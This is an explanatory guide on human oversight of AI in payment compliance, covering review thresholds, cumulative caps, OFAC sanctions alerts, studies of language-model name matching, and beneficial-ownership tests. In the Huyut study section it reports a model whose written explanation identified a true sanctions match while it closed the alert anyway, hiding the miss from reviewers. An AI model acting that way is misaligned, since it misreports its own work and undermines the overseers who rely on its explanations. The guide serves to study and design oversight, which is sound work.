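AI makes it harder to count how many people control a payment. When an AI agent prepares a payment and an employee approves it, the maker and the checker are different, and the employee may well catch the agent's mistakes. But if the same employee told the agent whom to pay, that employee controls the payment from start to finish, and the agent offers no protection against fraud. The approver should be someone who neither requested the payment nor wrote the agent's instructions for it.

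FDIC's point about proof also holds only if the approver looks at something the agent did not write, such as the invoice or the bank record. A second AI model may be a useful extra filter, and IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, but two similar models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A model's agreement also does not count as approval by an authorised person.

Delegated limits determine how much each person may approve. The board might let an analyst approve payments up to $10,000 and a manager up to $100,000, and require two managers above that. Software needs a limit too. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so the analyst could not set up an agent to send a single $50,000 payment. The agent could still send five payments of $10,000 unless the total is also limited.

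A checker can still miss a mistake. *Internal Control*, part of the OCC's Comptroller's Handbook for bank examiners, warns that even well-trained people become "distracted, careless, tired, or confused" while operating controls. Any estimate of a review's value has to allow for errors the reviewer misses.

### The amount at which a review pays

At one of the four levels of human involvement in IMDA's framework, a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. The firm has to choose that amount, and can do so by comparing the cost of a review with the loss the review prevents.

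Suppose the software prepares a payment of V dollars, and a share p of such payments go to the wrong recipient. After an error, the firm fails to recover a share u of the money. Without a review, its average loss per payment is p × u × V. A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors prevents p × d × u × V of that loss. If the review costs c, it breaks even when p × d × u × V = c, which gives

V = c / (p × d × u)

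Suppose a review costs $4 (four minutes of work at $60 an hour), 0.2% of payments are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. If the firm can recover nothing, u is 1 and V is 4 / (0.002 × 0.8 × 1), or $2,500. If it can usually recover 90% of the money, u is 0.1 and V rises to $25,000, so two payments of the same size can need different treatment.

The error rate matters just as much, so a firm should estimate it separately for each kind of payment. If 2% of payments to recently changed bank details go to the wrong account, the break-even amount falls from $2,500 to $250.

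A similar calculation works for a second approver, who can catch only the errors the first one missed, or 20% of them in this example. If the second approver catches 80% of those, the extra review pays for itself above 4 / (0.002 × 0.2 × 0.8), or $12,500. That catch rate is probably optimistic, because the remaining errors are the harder ones and the second approver may trust the first. At a catch rate of 20%, the amount is $50,000. Fraud may justify a second approver at a lower amount, since a dishonest first approver catches none of their own thefts.

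### Where the formula fails

Legal duties apply however small the amount at stake. From July 2027, a payment firm in the EU must provide the human intervention that Article 76(5) requires, even if a new customer expects to process only $900 a month. The formula also leaves out any harm that costs the firm nothing. When software refuses a refund, the firm loses no money, so the formula would never justify a review, however unfair the refusals were.

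Firms also rarely know p precisely. If a firm checks 1,000 of the software's payments and finds no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. A system that gets 0.2% of payments wrong has about a 13% chance of passing that test. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate after n error-free trials could plausibly be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.3%, which gives a break-even amount of about $1,670. The firm should use this cautious figure, because an estimate of zero would imply that no payment is ever large enough to review. It should also start measuring again whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

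The threshold can also change the error rate. Once fraudsters learn that requests under $2,500 go through without review, many will ask for $2,400, and past data will understate the risk just below the threshold. Reviewing a random share of smaller payments makes the threshold less useful to them.

If reviewers catch only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the break-even amount doubles to $5,000, so the calculation favors reviewing less even when the low catch rate comes from careless reviewing. Before reviewing less, the firm should find out why its reviewers miss so many errors.

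The formula's most costly omission is that one fault can repeat across many payments. For example, a firm might make 10,000 payouts of $500 each. At the assumed values, reviewing one payout costs $4 and prevents an average loss of 80 cents, so review isn't worthwhile under the formula. If errors occur independently, about 20 payouts go wrong and the firm loses $10,000, a quarter of the $40,000 it would cost to review them all.

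But software errors often have a common cause. If a faulty update attaches the wrong bank account to every payout in a batch, the firm loses $5 million, even though each payout is far below $2,500. Suppose this happens to one batch in 500 and the other batches have no errors. The error rate is still 0.2% and the average loss per batch still $10,000, so the formula gives the same answer. But the faulty batch might bankrupt a small payment firm that could absorb the scattered errors for years.

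When payouts leave together, a fault shared by all of them is inexpensive to catch. A person who opens five before release spends $20 of working time and would almost certainly notice if all five were wrong. The same five checks would have only about a 1% chance of including one of the 20 scattered errors. It therefore makes sense to review the batch as a whole even where reviewing each payment would waste money.

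### Limits on the running total

An agent often sends payments one at a time throughout the day, so there is no batch to inspect. IMDA warns that agents act too fast for people to stop every unauthorised action, and that a mistake in one step can grow through the later ones. It gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads other software to order far too much. The framework recommends limiting how often an agent may use a tool. Banks have a close equivalent. Wire transfer training from Macha (2024), a payments association, lists limits on both value and velocity, which usually means the number or total value of payments in a given period.

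A cumulative cap limits the total that software may release before a person checks its work. To set it, the firm first decides L, the largest loss it would accept from a single fault. If it cannot recover a share u of the money released, the highest safe cap is L / u. A firm that could accept a loss of $50,000 and expects to recover nothing would therefore set the cap at $50,000. In the earlier example, the software would then stop after 100 payouts, and the firm would lose $50,000 instead of $5 million. A firm that expects to recover some of the money should use a low estimate of how much, because recovering money from a thousand recipients is harder than recovering it from one.

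The cap should reset only after a check that could expose a fault, such as an employee comparing a sample of payments with the original instructions. If it reset automatically at midnight, a fault that lost $50,000 a day would also cost $5 million after 100 days. If the employee just clicks "continue" without checking, the cap only delays the loss.

A cap also has to cover all payments that could fail together because they rely on the same model, rule or data file. A limit for each shop would not have helped in the example, since every payout went to a different shop. Separate limits for each customer and recipient are still useful against someone who splits a large payment into small ones. For actions in which no money leaves the firm, such as refusing refunds, the firm can cap the number of cases.

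A firm that pays out $5 million a day would reach a $50,000 cap 100 times a day. At five checks each time, the reviews would cost an affordable $2,000 a day, but the work would tire the reviewers. The firm could raise the cap if an ordinary program, independent of the AI, first compares every payout with the shop's recorded balance and stored bank account. This comparison would not catch an error in the stored account, so changes to bank details need a separate control.

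IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if the approver cannot be reached or no policy covers that kind of action. This is usually right for payments, but a cap that stops wages on a Friday evening also harms people. A firm that relies on caps therefore needs someone on duty with the authority to check and release the money.

### The authority matrix

The firm can now assign each action to one of four levels, choosing the strictest level whose condition the action meets. An action that the law reserves for people needs at least one approver, whatever its scores. An action that scores 2 for repetition also needs a cumulative cap, even when a person approves each case, because a tired approver can repeat an error too. Raising a cap or moving an action to a less strict level should require two approvers, since one change can affect thousands of later payments.

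| Level | Condition | Example action | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Every score is 0 | Send a customer's message to the right support team | Staff notice misdirected messages and move them |
| Automatic with later sampling | At least one score is above 0, but neither condition for approval applies | Refund $30 to the card that paid | A cumulative cap, and a person who checks a random sample while the firm can still recover money |
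| One approver | Value and permanence both score at least 1, or effect on the customer scores 2 | Change the bank account that receives a shop's payouts | The approver confirms the change with the shop, using contact details already on file |
| Two approvers | Value scores 2 and permanence scores at least 1 | Send $400,000 to a recipient the firm has never paid | Two people who did not request the payment check the recipient separately |

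## Sanctions alerts: release, reject or block

The authority matrix gives little weight to small payments, so it is a poor guide to sanctions alerts. A $40 transfer to a listed person can break US law just as a $400,000 transfer can. But nearly all alerts are false positives, and sending each one to two approvers would delay thousands of innocent payments. A firm therefore has to decide what software can finish on its own and what needs a person.

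### From a list update to a report

Imagine that a customer of a US money transmitter wants to send $300 to a man in Istanbul called Abdurrahman. The firm's work on this payment began earlier, when it loaded the latest sanctions lists. OFAC, the US sanctions office, updates its lists often, and a filter running on last week's version cannot find a name that OFAC added yesterday. The main list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. (The law also blocks companies that no list names, if blocked persons own half or more of them.)

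The firm's software compares the recipient's name with the list, finds an Abd al-Rahman with a similar surname and raises an alert. It also puts the payment on hold while the firm finds out whether the recipient is the man on the list and, if he is, what the law requires.

In September 2026, OFAC revised its advice on gathering this evidence. The firm should first check which list produced the alert, because screening software often searches other lists too, such as the FBI's Most Wanted. It should then compare the whole list entry, including aliases, date of birth, nationality and identity numbers, with what it knows about the party to the payment, and ask for documents if it knows too little. If only the surname matches, the alert is probably false. A matching address may also mean little, since businesses can share one. The firm may proceed if it "can reasonably determine the match is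 not valid". OFAC used to ask firms with a likely match to call its hotline, but it now declines to confirm matches or false positives.

The September advice does not say whether a person has to make that determination. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) comes closer to requiring a person. It notes that software flags some payments unconnected with sanctions, and that this is where "human intervention becomes critical". This recommendation is about research and does not reserve the decision for a person, but a firm whose software closed a true match without human involvement should expect OFAC to bring it up.

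### Liability without knowledge

Civil liability for sanctions violations is often strict, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), so a US firm may be liable even if it had no reason to know it was doing something prohibited. If Abdurrahman turns out to be the listed man, the firm cannot defend the payment by showing that its model is right 99% of the time.

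OFAC considers the firm's care when deciding how to respond to a violation. It may treat a risk-based compliance programme and prompt fixes as mitigating factors, and it may halve the base penalty if the firm reports the violation itself. In January 2025, the maximum penalty for each violation of the statute behind most sanctions programmes was $377,700.

OFAC can bring most cases up to ten years after the violation, and firms must keep their transaction records for ten years. They should also record how they investigated each alert and what information they relied on. A similarity score alone is not enough, and the firm will probably have replaced the model that produced it by the time anyone asks about the alert.

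Since June 2022, the UK has allowed civil penalties for sanctions breaches without proof that the firm knew it was breaching them. EU asset-freeze regulations generally protect a firm that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was committing a breach. That protection may be weak after an alert, because the alert gives the firm a cause to suspect one.

### Blocking and rejecting

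Once the firm concludes that a match is true, it has to read the rules of the relevant sanctions programme. Those rules determine which of three outcomes applies under US law.

| Decision | When it applies | What happens to the money | Report to OFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | A blocked person has an interest in the payment | The firm freezes it in a separate, interest-bearing account in the United States | Within 10 business days, then every year while the firm holds it |
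| Reject | The rules prohibit the payment, but no blocked person has an interest in it | The firm refuses the payment and returns the money | Within 10 business days |
| Process | The match is false, or an exemption or licence covers the payment | The payment continues | No blocking or rejection report |

A firm may have to reject a payment to a North Korean business if no blocked person is involved, but it must block a payment to somebody on the SDN List. If it confuses the two, it either returns money that the law required it to freeze or freezes money that it should have returned. Choosing correctly requires interpreting the sanctions rules, so a model's skill at comparing names is not evidence that it can make this choice.

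Under US sanctions regulations (31 CFR 501.603), a firm must report a blocked payment within ten business days. If it blocks a payment on Monday 7 December 2026, for example, it must report it by Monday 21 December. By 30 September each year, it must also report everything it held blocked on 30 June. Section 501.604 sets the same ten-business-day deadline for rejected transactions, and OFAC's *Reports on rejected transactions* applies it to any US person, not only banks. According to OFAC, every rejection report must state who is submitting it, the date and the legal authority for rejecting, and include any relevant documents the firm received. Software can draft these reports, but the person who approves the rejection should confirm the legal authority.

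OFAC describes the start of the blocking deadline in two ways, as the date the property "becomes blocked" and as the date of the firm's action. These dates may differ if a payment is held for two weeks before anyone confirms the match, because the listed person had an interest in the money all along. Counting from the first day of the hold is safer.

OFAC says a firm that has blocked someone's money through mistaken identity may release it without a licence, but must then file an unblocking report within ten business days. If the original decision to block was right, the firm may be penalised for releasing the money. Unblocking also overrules a colleague who judged the match to be true, so it makes sense to require two approvers whatever the amount. Blocking or rejecting a payment needs at least one approver, because either can leave a customer unable to pay its bills. The hold can be automatic,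 provided somebody reviews it soon, because the payment can still be released, rejected or blocked.

### Three acts called "clearing"

Vendors and compliance teams often speak of "clearing" alerts, and the word can refer to three different acts:

- **Lowering an alert's priority** moves it down the queue. The payment stays on hold, so this is preparation.
- **Closing an alert as a false match** records the conclusion that the party is not the sanctioned person.
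- **Releasing the payment** lets the money move.

One payment can raise several alerts, for example on the recipient, the recipient's bank and an address. Closing the alert on Abdurrahman should not release the $300 while the alert on his bank is still open. Many screening systems can also suppress a match that someone has already closed, so one mistaken closure may let through every later payment to the same person. The firm should therefore grant permission to close alerts separately from permission to release payments, and reopen closed alerts when the list entry or the customer's details change.

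A payment can also go out before anyone has reviewed its alert. At Payoneer, a New York money transmitter, the system automatically released flagged payments when reviewers fell behind. In its corrected account of the settlement, OFAC (2021) listed this as one of four kinds of failure at the company, which agreed to pay $1,385,901.40 over 2,220 apparent violations between February 2013 and February 2018. Payoneer's matching was also too weak to flag some names close to SDN entries, it did not screen bank identifier codes, and it paid too little attention to sanctioned places such as Crimea, although it held customers' addresses and IP data.

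OFAC did not publish how many violations each failure caused, but it reported that 19 payments were on behalf of listed persons and 2,201 were for parties in sanctioned places. The faults in matching names and bank codes probably explain few payments beyond the 19, while the backlog releases could have contributed to either group. The $1.4 million settlement therefore cannot be attributed to automatic release alone. OFAC stressed the importance of "holding flagged payments until they have been reviewed", and Payoneer now keeps them on hold during a backlog. A time-out that sends undecided payments would again let flagged payments through without review.

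The payments averaged about $358, so a typical one would have gone through without review under the break-even formula's $2,500 threshold from the earlier example. The formula counts only money lost to a wrong recipient, but the maximum penalty in this case was more than $654 million for payments worth less than $800,000 in total. A firm should therefore not use payment size to decide whether a person needs to review a sanctions alert.

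### How well language models tell names apart

The Federal Reserve staff study by Allen and Hatfield tested how well models compare names and addresses, the step that comes before any of these decisions. The researchers took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four alternatives: an identical string, an unrelated one, a close variant that should match and a close variant that should not. This gave 2,756 comparisons for each model. They wrote the close variants with help from GPT-4o, which was not in the main test, and reviewed them in small batches.

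The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four families (Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova). Each model scored the similarity of every pair from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a match at thresholds between 80 and 95. On the raw text, the larger models found 40% more true matches than the average fuzzy method. Some of that advantage came from recognising abbreviations such as "Ltd" for "Limited", and it fell to about 17% after the researchers standardised them. The 11% quoted earlier is the advantage over the best fuzzy method. The smaller models matched that gain but cut false positives by 80%, compared with 92% for the larger ones.

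To save time, Allen and Hatfield propose a cascade that accepts exact matches, treats fuzzy scores below 45 as non-matches and scores above 98 as matches, and sends only the remaining pairs to a language model. This cut the average time for 400 comparisons from 180 seconds to 99, or to 49 with the fastest of the larger models. But they chose the two cut-offs using results from their own data, so a firm would have to set its own and test them on new cases.

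The study is also limited to ten countries and to strings in the Roman alphabet. It excludes the names of individuals, such as Abdurrahman's, because OFAC's lists contain so many phonetic spellings of them. It does not reproduce a production system, where the software searches a whole list and true matches are very rare.

The labels are also open to question. In one example from the data, "Mellat Ins. Co." counts as the same company as "Mellat Insurance Company", but "Mellot Insurance Corp." counts as a different one. Nobody can be sure of that from the names alone, because "Mellot" could be a typing error or a deliberate change to get past the filter. The 92% therefore partly measures how well the models' answers match the researchers' idea of a meaningful difference. It is better evidence for using language models to rank alerts, or to close them where other evidence agrees, than for closing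 them on the name alone.

### Tests from 2026

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on samples from a set of 755,540 labelled pairs of real records. The labels come from the work of analysts at OpenSanctions, which compiles sanctions data from public sources. The analysts judge whether two records describe the same person or company, and about a third of the labels followed automatically from other matches.

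| System | Share of true matches found | Share of claimed matches that were true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher | 99.4% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.1% | 99.1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 is more accurate overall than the rule-based matcher (93% against 85%), but it would be much more dangerous for sanctions screening because it misses about 8% of true matches, while the matcher misses 0.6%. GPT-4o did slightly better than the newer GPT-5.2 Pro, so a firm should not assume that a model upgrade makes screening safer. Smith and colleagues found that the models struggled with names in different scripts and gave too much weight to trivial discrepancies, such as dates that differed by one day. The instructions may have encouraged the second problem by telling the models to look for conflicts. The test compared database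 records with each other, whereas a payment message often contains much less information.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) comes closer to the work of closing alerts. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, created 12,200 synthetic customers, including 1,200 people on the UK or EU sanctions lists with altered names or birth dates. Three models that a bank can run on its own computers decided the resulting alerts under a written policy, which let them close an alert only on clear evidence, meaning an incompatible birth date or a truly different name. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that checked only birth dates.

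The models saved investigators a lot of work, sending them between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent people per 1,000 customers, compared with 24.4 under the rule. But they also closed the alerts on 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed persons whom the filter had flagged. Huyut had registered a safety test in advance, which a model passed if its miss rate was shown to be no more than two percentage points above the rule's. All three models passed, but only because a programming error had given 21 listed persons birth dates that conflicted with the list. The rule closed their alerts, as the policy required, and these counted as misses. With those 21 excluded, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed the test.

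Each model had a different weakness. One treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy ruled this out. Another mistook reordered or mistyped names for different names. The third described the match correctly but closed the alert anyway in 17 of its 24 misses, so a reviewer who read only its explanation would have found nothing wrong.

Huyut suggests letting an ordinary rule compare the dates and a model judge only the names, but did not test this combination. A program can also stop an alert from being closed when closing it would contradict the model's own findings. Neither measure helps when the fuzzy filter raises no alert. It found only 69% of listed persons whose Arabic names were spelled the Turkish way, as Abdurrahman's is, and a second search method raised this to 74%. A firm with many Turkish customers might therefore gain more from a better filter than from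 a better reviewer.

### Who may accept a miss rate

To see what a small miss rate means at scale, assume a firm handles 1,000,000 payments a day. Its filter raises 5,000 alerts, of which 5 are true. An AI system closes 90% of the false alerts and wrongly closes 1% of the true ones. People review the rest, spending six minutes on each.

| Per day | People review every alert | AI closes some alerts first |
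|---|---|---|
| Alerts for people to review | 5,000 | About 504 |
| Review time | 500 hours | About 50 hours |
| True matches that the AI wrongly closes | 0 | 0.05 |

At the assumed miss rate of 1%, the AI would wrongly close 12.5 true matches over 250 working days. Huyut measured higher miss rates, of 1.6% to 2.2%, which would mean 20 to 27.5 wrong closures a year. The real figure would depend on how often listed persons' details are misspelled or incomplete.

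People miss matches too, as OFAC's PayPal case and its 2022 American Express case illustrate. If reviewers facing 5,000 alerts a day wrongly close 5% of true matches, they miss 62.5 a year without AI. If a shorter queue cuts their error rate to 3%, the AI and reviewers together miss about 50. The AI therefore makes screening safer if it helps bring the reviewers' own error rate below about 4%, and more dangerous if it does not. If a firm uses the saving to cut the review team by 90%, the remaining reviewers have the same workload as before, and the firm should not expect them to improve.

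At $60 an hour, the system saves about $27,000 a day, or some $540,000 for each match it misses. That is more than the $377,700 maximum penalty per violation quoted earlier, but it does not justify accepting the misses, because paying a penalty does not make the payment legal. Wilful or reckless conduct is the first factor OFAC considers in enforcement, and a memo that weighed penalties against wage savings would be damaging evidence. A single wrong closure can also let through many payments, each of which may be a separate violation.

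No screening system finds everything, and OFAC encourages firms to take a risk-based approach that includes management commitment as one of its five elements. Senior management should therefore decide what miss rate to tolerate, on the compliance officer's written advice. The decision should not be left to a vendor's default threshold or to a product team that wants faster payments. Management's acceptance authorises staff to run the system, but it does not excuse the firm if a payment reaches a listed person.

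Management should also see the miss rate for each kind of name, since it could be 10% for Arabic names even if the average is 1%. To measure these rates, the firm has to test the system on known matches, because random checks of closed alerts would find too few misses. In the example, only about one closed alert in 90,000 is a true match, so a reviewer who rechecked 100 a day would find one every three or four years. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, the firm needs to test about 300 known matches without a single miss to support a claim of 1%.

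Until it has that evidence, a cautious firm can let software close an alert and release the payment when hard facts rule out a match, such as when the sanctions listing is for a ship rather than a person or the birth dates are decades apart. If the match depends on whether two spellings are versions of the same name, the model can prepare the comparison and a person can close the alert.

### When the payment takes ten seconds

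Under the European Union's Instant Payments Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2024/886), an instant transfer in euros must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, which leaves no time for a six-minute review. When firms screened every such transfer, a false alert often led to a refused payment.

The EU's solution was to move the check from the payment to the customer. Since January 2025, firms that offer instant transfers have had to compare their own customers with the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once every calendar day, and immediately after a new or amended measure takes effect. They may not repeat that check on the payer or the recipient during the transfer, so each firm relies on the other to have screened its own customer. The ban doesn't cover checks required by other kinds of sanctions or by anti-money-laundering law, but those must also fit into the ten seconds. Many non-bank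 payment firms have until April 2027 to begin offering instant transfers.

This gives reviewers more time but makes each of their decisions more important. If a person or a model wrongly closes an alert on a customer, no EU list check during a later transfer will catch the mistake. The daily check might, unless the system suppresses previously closed matches. Firms that offer instant transfers therefore have a strong reason to let only people close customer alerts, even if software closes some alerts on slower payments. There should also be far fewer customer alerts, since most customers and list entries do not change from one day to the next.

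The United States has no equivalent ban. In guidance from September 2022, OFAC leaves each financial institution to decide "whether and how to screen" instant payments according to its own risks. It considers purely domestic systems less risky, because US banks should already be screening their customers. Cross-border payments carry more risk, as do payments that are unusually large for the customer or go to a new foreign recipient. OFAC also encourages firms to use AI tools where appropriate, which may reduce false positives.

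The EU removes one check to protect the ten-second limit, but OFAC would let some payments miss their speed target. It encourages payment systems to allow "exception processing", which takes a suspicious payment out of automatic processing so the firm has time to investigate. It also says the need for speed should not discourage firms from setting up risk-based controls.

A US firm could use a language model to limit the number of exceptions, but the model would have to finish its checks in time. Allen and Hatfield measured an average of 0.45 seconds per comparison, so checking one name against 20 possible matches in sequence would take nine seconds. The firm could run the comparisons in parallel or use the cascade, and treat any payment the model has not finished checking in time as an exception. If a payment system has no exception route, the firm should decline to send the flagged payment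 but keep the money on hold until a person has decided the alert, because the law may require the firm to block those funds rather than return them.

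## Accepting, re-rating and exiting business customers

Sanctions screening looks for names that are on a list, so it misses an unlisted company that a listed person owns through two other companies, unless somebody has already traced the owners. KYB checks have to identify those owners, preferably before the customer takes its first payment.

Much of the work on a KYB file is looking up and copying information, so AI can prepare nearly all of it. But a file with errors looks much like a correct one, so the approver needs the evidence behind each step and some idea of what usually goes wrong at that step.

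| Step | What AI can prepare | What the approver must see | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry data | The company's number, address, directors and filing history | The extract, with the dates of the search and of the last filing | A stale entry, such as a director who resigned in spring |
| Ownership chart | Every company between the customer and the people at the top | The percentage, source and date of each link | A missing layer |
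| Beneficial owners | The legal tests and the people who meet them | The calculation, and any control that does not come from shares | The wrong test for the country |
| Business model | A comparison of the website, the stated activity and expected sales | Pages from the site and documents from suppliers | A summary of the applicant's own marketing |
| Adverse media (bad press) | A search, with the relevant articles picked out | The article, and the facts that connect it to this person | A wrong namesake or an invented source |
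| Risk rating | A score and the factors behind it | Each factor, its source and what is still unknown | An earlier mistake counted as a fact |
| Decision | A recommendation with draft reasons | The recommendation beside the unresolved points | An open question missing from the summary |

A registry extract downloaded today describes the company as of its last filing, which may be eleven months old. If an AI agent writes "directors confirmed today", that date is only when it searched the registry. If the last filing is old, the firm should ask the company for more recent information. For higher-risk customers, AMLA's draft standard *Article 25 Additional information on the customer and the beneficial owners* (2026) would have firms obtain further information to satisfy themselves that the ownership details are authentic and accurate, or to assess the customer's reputation.

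The business model is easier to fake because the applicant writes the website. If the espresso company's site describes it as a family importer with a showroom, a language model will probably repeat this in the file, where it looks like a verified fact. An invoice from the machines' manufacturer is better evidence, and the approver should be able to open it.

An error in one step can also affect later ones. Suppose the media search wrongly attributes another person's fraud conviction to the company's director. The risk score rises from 35 to 82, the recommendation changes to "refuse", and the draft letter mentions elevated risk. An approver sees three documents that agree, but all of them rest on one article about the wrong person. The software therefore has to recalculate the score when somebody removes a source it relies on.

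### Half of a half

Suppose company Y applies for an account. Company X owns 50% of Y, and a man on OFAC's SDN List owns 50% of X. Software that multiplies the two stakes calculates an indirect interest of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the file shows only this figure, he looks like a minority investor.

Under US law Y is blocked. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) treats any entity as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, whether or not the entity is on a list. Firms have to apply this 50 percent rule one level at a time. The man owns 50% of X, so X is blocked. X owns 50% of Y, so Y is blocked too. If Y owned half of a company Z, the man's multiplied share of Z would be 12.5%, but Z would still be blocked.

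The EU's beneficial ownership rules have a different purpose, which is to identify the people behind a company. From 10 July 2027, firms will multiply the stakes along each ownership chain and add the results. Under Article 52 of the EU's AML Regulation, the threshold is 25% of the shares, voting rights or other ownership interest. The man's 25% just meets it, so he will be a beneficial owner of Y.

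Article 54 makes an exception for chains in which ownership and control sit at different levels. It counts as a beneficial owner anyone who controls a company with a direct ownership interest in the customer. Under Article 53, control through shares means 50% plus one, so the man's exact half of X is not enough by itself. But if he owned 60% of X, and X owned 30% of Y, he would control X and be a beneficial owner of Y, although multiplying the two stakes gives only 18%. OFAC's ownership rule would not block Y in that case, because X owns less than half of it.

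So a company can be blocked even if the sanctioned person is not a beneficial owner, and it can have a sanctioned beneficial owner without being blocked. Company Z is the dangerous case for a payment firm because the man's 12.5% does not count as an ownership interest under Article 52, so a firm that screens only Z's beneficial owners would never search for his name.

He might still count as a beneficial owner by other means. Article 51 requires firms to always look for control that does not come from ownership, even if they have already found an owner. Such control can come from a right to appoint most of the board, a veto attached to the shares, family ties or a nominee who holds shares on somebody's instructions. A man with exactly half the votes can often block decisions, but it is unclear whether this amounts to a "relevant" veto right. Software can find the shareholders' agreement and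 mark the clauses, but a person should decide what they mean.

Until July 2027 the answer in the EU is less certain still. The current directive sets the threshold at *more than* 25%, and in October 2022 a law firm asked the EBA, the EU's banking authority, which of three methods to use:

- Multiplication gives exactly 25%, so the man is not an owner of Y.
- The "rolling" test follows every link above 25% upwards, so he is.
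- The "dominance" test looks for somebody with more than 50% of a company that holds more than 25% of Y, and he falls just short.

The law firm argued that multiplication makes it very easy to avoid naming an owner. The EBA's website still lists the question as under review. In Germany, according to Deloitte's *Geldwäsche Compliance*, stakes must exceed 50% at each level and firms may not multiply them. JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* calls the move to multiplication a significant change. A firm whose software uses a national method will have to replace that method.

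The Council of the EU's sanctions guidance (2024), like the US rule, treats a company as owned if listed persons hold 50% or more. It adds the stakes of different listed persons together, so holdings of 30% and 25% are enough, but firms can rebut the result case by case. The UK requires more than 50%, according to the *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) from OFSI, the UK's financial sanctions office, so exactly half does not count as ownership. But UK law also covers a company if it is reasonable to expect that a listed person could get their way in most cases or in significant respects if they chose to. Proof that they have never tried does not rule this out.

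| Test | Result for company Y | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions: 50 percent rule | Blocked | In force |
| EU sanctions: ownership and control | Owned by the listed man if the firm applies the test at each level, though evidence may rebut this | In force |
| UK sanctions: ownership and control | Not owned, but he may control it | In force; the government is considering "50% or more" |
| EU anti-money-laundering directive | He is a beneficial owner under one of three methods | In force until July 2027 |
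| EU AML Regulation | He is a beneficial owner, with exactly 25% | Adopted; applies from 10 July 2027 |

An ordinary program can run all these tests once it has the ownership chain, and it will multiply more reliably than a language model. The approver still needs to see a dated chart of the chain, with every person and company on it screened, because the percentage leaves out some of the evidence, such as a recent sale. If the man sold 1% of X the week before his listing, X falls to 49% and passes the ownership test. The Council treats even a small sale at such a time as a possible sign that the seller has kept control, particularly if it takes him below the threshold. OFAC advises caution when a blocked person holds a significant stake below 50% or may control a company in some other way.

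### An agent that searches for bad press

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) tested an AI agent on the adverse media step. The agent searches the web for a name, takes the top ten results and selects the passages most relevant to its questions. For each document, a language model gives scores from 0 to 1 for its confidence that the document describes a person of that name, how negative the description is and how risky the person's activity is. The model then uses all the scores and their justifications to produce a final score for the risk of doing business with the person.

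The researchers compared four groups of people: prolific computer scientists, whom they assumed to be clean; politically exposed persons (people who hold or have held prominent public office); people on financial regulators' watchlists; and people on OFAC's SDN List. They ran the test with three models.

| Average final score | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
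| Politically exposed persons | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| Regulators' watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| SDN List | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

All three models separate the computer scientists from the sanctioned people very clearly. This result is of little use to a payment firm, which can search the SDN List directly. The agent's web search for a listed person may well return news of the listing itself, which would give the agent the answer.

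The watchlist row is more relevant because a media search should find applicants whom a regulator has fined or banned. The averages in that row are low. Scores cannot be below zero, so an average of 0.179 means that at most 36% of the group scored 0.5 or more. A firm that investigated only scores of 0.5 or more would have passed at least 64% of these people. It could choose a lower threshold, but Chernakov and colleagues give no error rates for any threshold and describe calibrating the scores as an open problem.

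They also did not establish whether each person really had adverse press coverage. They expected the politicians to have some, yet took that group's low scores as a sign that the system grades risk properly. The average score of 0.07 could mean that the politicians were mostly honest or that the agent missed the scandals.

Real applicants differ from all four groups. The test includes no companies, and the agent reads only English. A leading computer scientist has many papers and university pages, so most of the ten results will probably be about the right person. The espresso company's director may have nothing written about her, in which case the results will be about other people with her name.

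The wording of the identity question makes this worse. The question is whether the document describes "a person named" X, so an article about a convicted namesake should get full marks. The system accepts extra details such as a date of birth, but the standard question does not include them. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge the danger of confusing namesakes and recommend human review of the justifications in serious cases. That will not be enough if the justification is wrong but plausible. The approver should read the article itself and note what connects it to the applicant, such as an employer, a town or an age.

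An invented source is easier to catch. The agent stores the address, title and retrieval time of each page, so a simple program can check that the agent downloaded a cited page and that any quoted words appear in it. The program cannot check whether the model understood the page. The agent also does not give older stories less weight, so the file should show the date of each event.

### Four decisions from one file

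Based on the completed file, a firm can accept the company, refuse it, change the level of checks or end the relationship. In the EU, Article 76(5) will require meaningful human intervention when these decisions result from automated processes. Outside the EU, the authority matrix still requires an approver when a refusal or exit could leave a business unable to trade. Each decision needs its own button and record because the evidence that justifies one may not justify another.

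A firm can **accept** a company without giving it everything it asked for. If the approver believes the espresso company but is waiting for a supplier's invoice, the firm can set a low monthly limit or hold the first payout for longer, provided it has completed the due diligence the law requires. This reduces what the firm could lose if accepting the company turns out to be a mistake. If a blocked person owns the company, however, even a small account is prohibited.

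A firm may **refuse** a customer because it does not want the risk or because sanctions law forbids the relationship, and Article 21 of the EU's AML Regulation will require it to refuse if it cannot complete due diligence. The record should show which ground applies. If the firm cites "regulatory reasons" when it actually dislikes a shop's industry, the shop may waste weeks collecting documents that will not change the decision. If the doubt concerns a namesake or an old registry entry, the firm should ask the applicant before refusing, in neutral terms that do not disclose any suspicion report.

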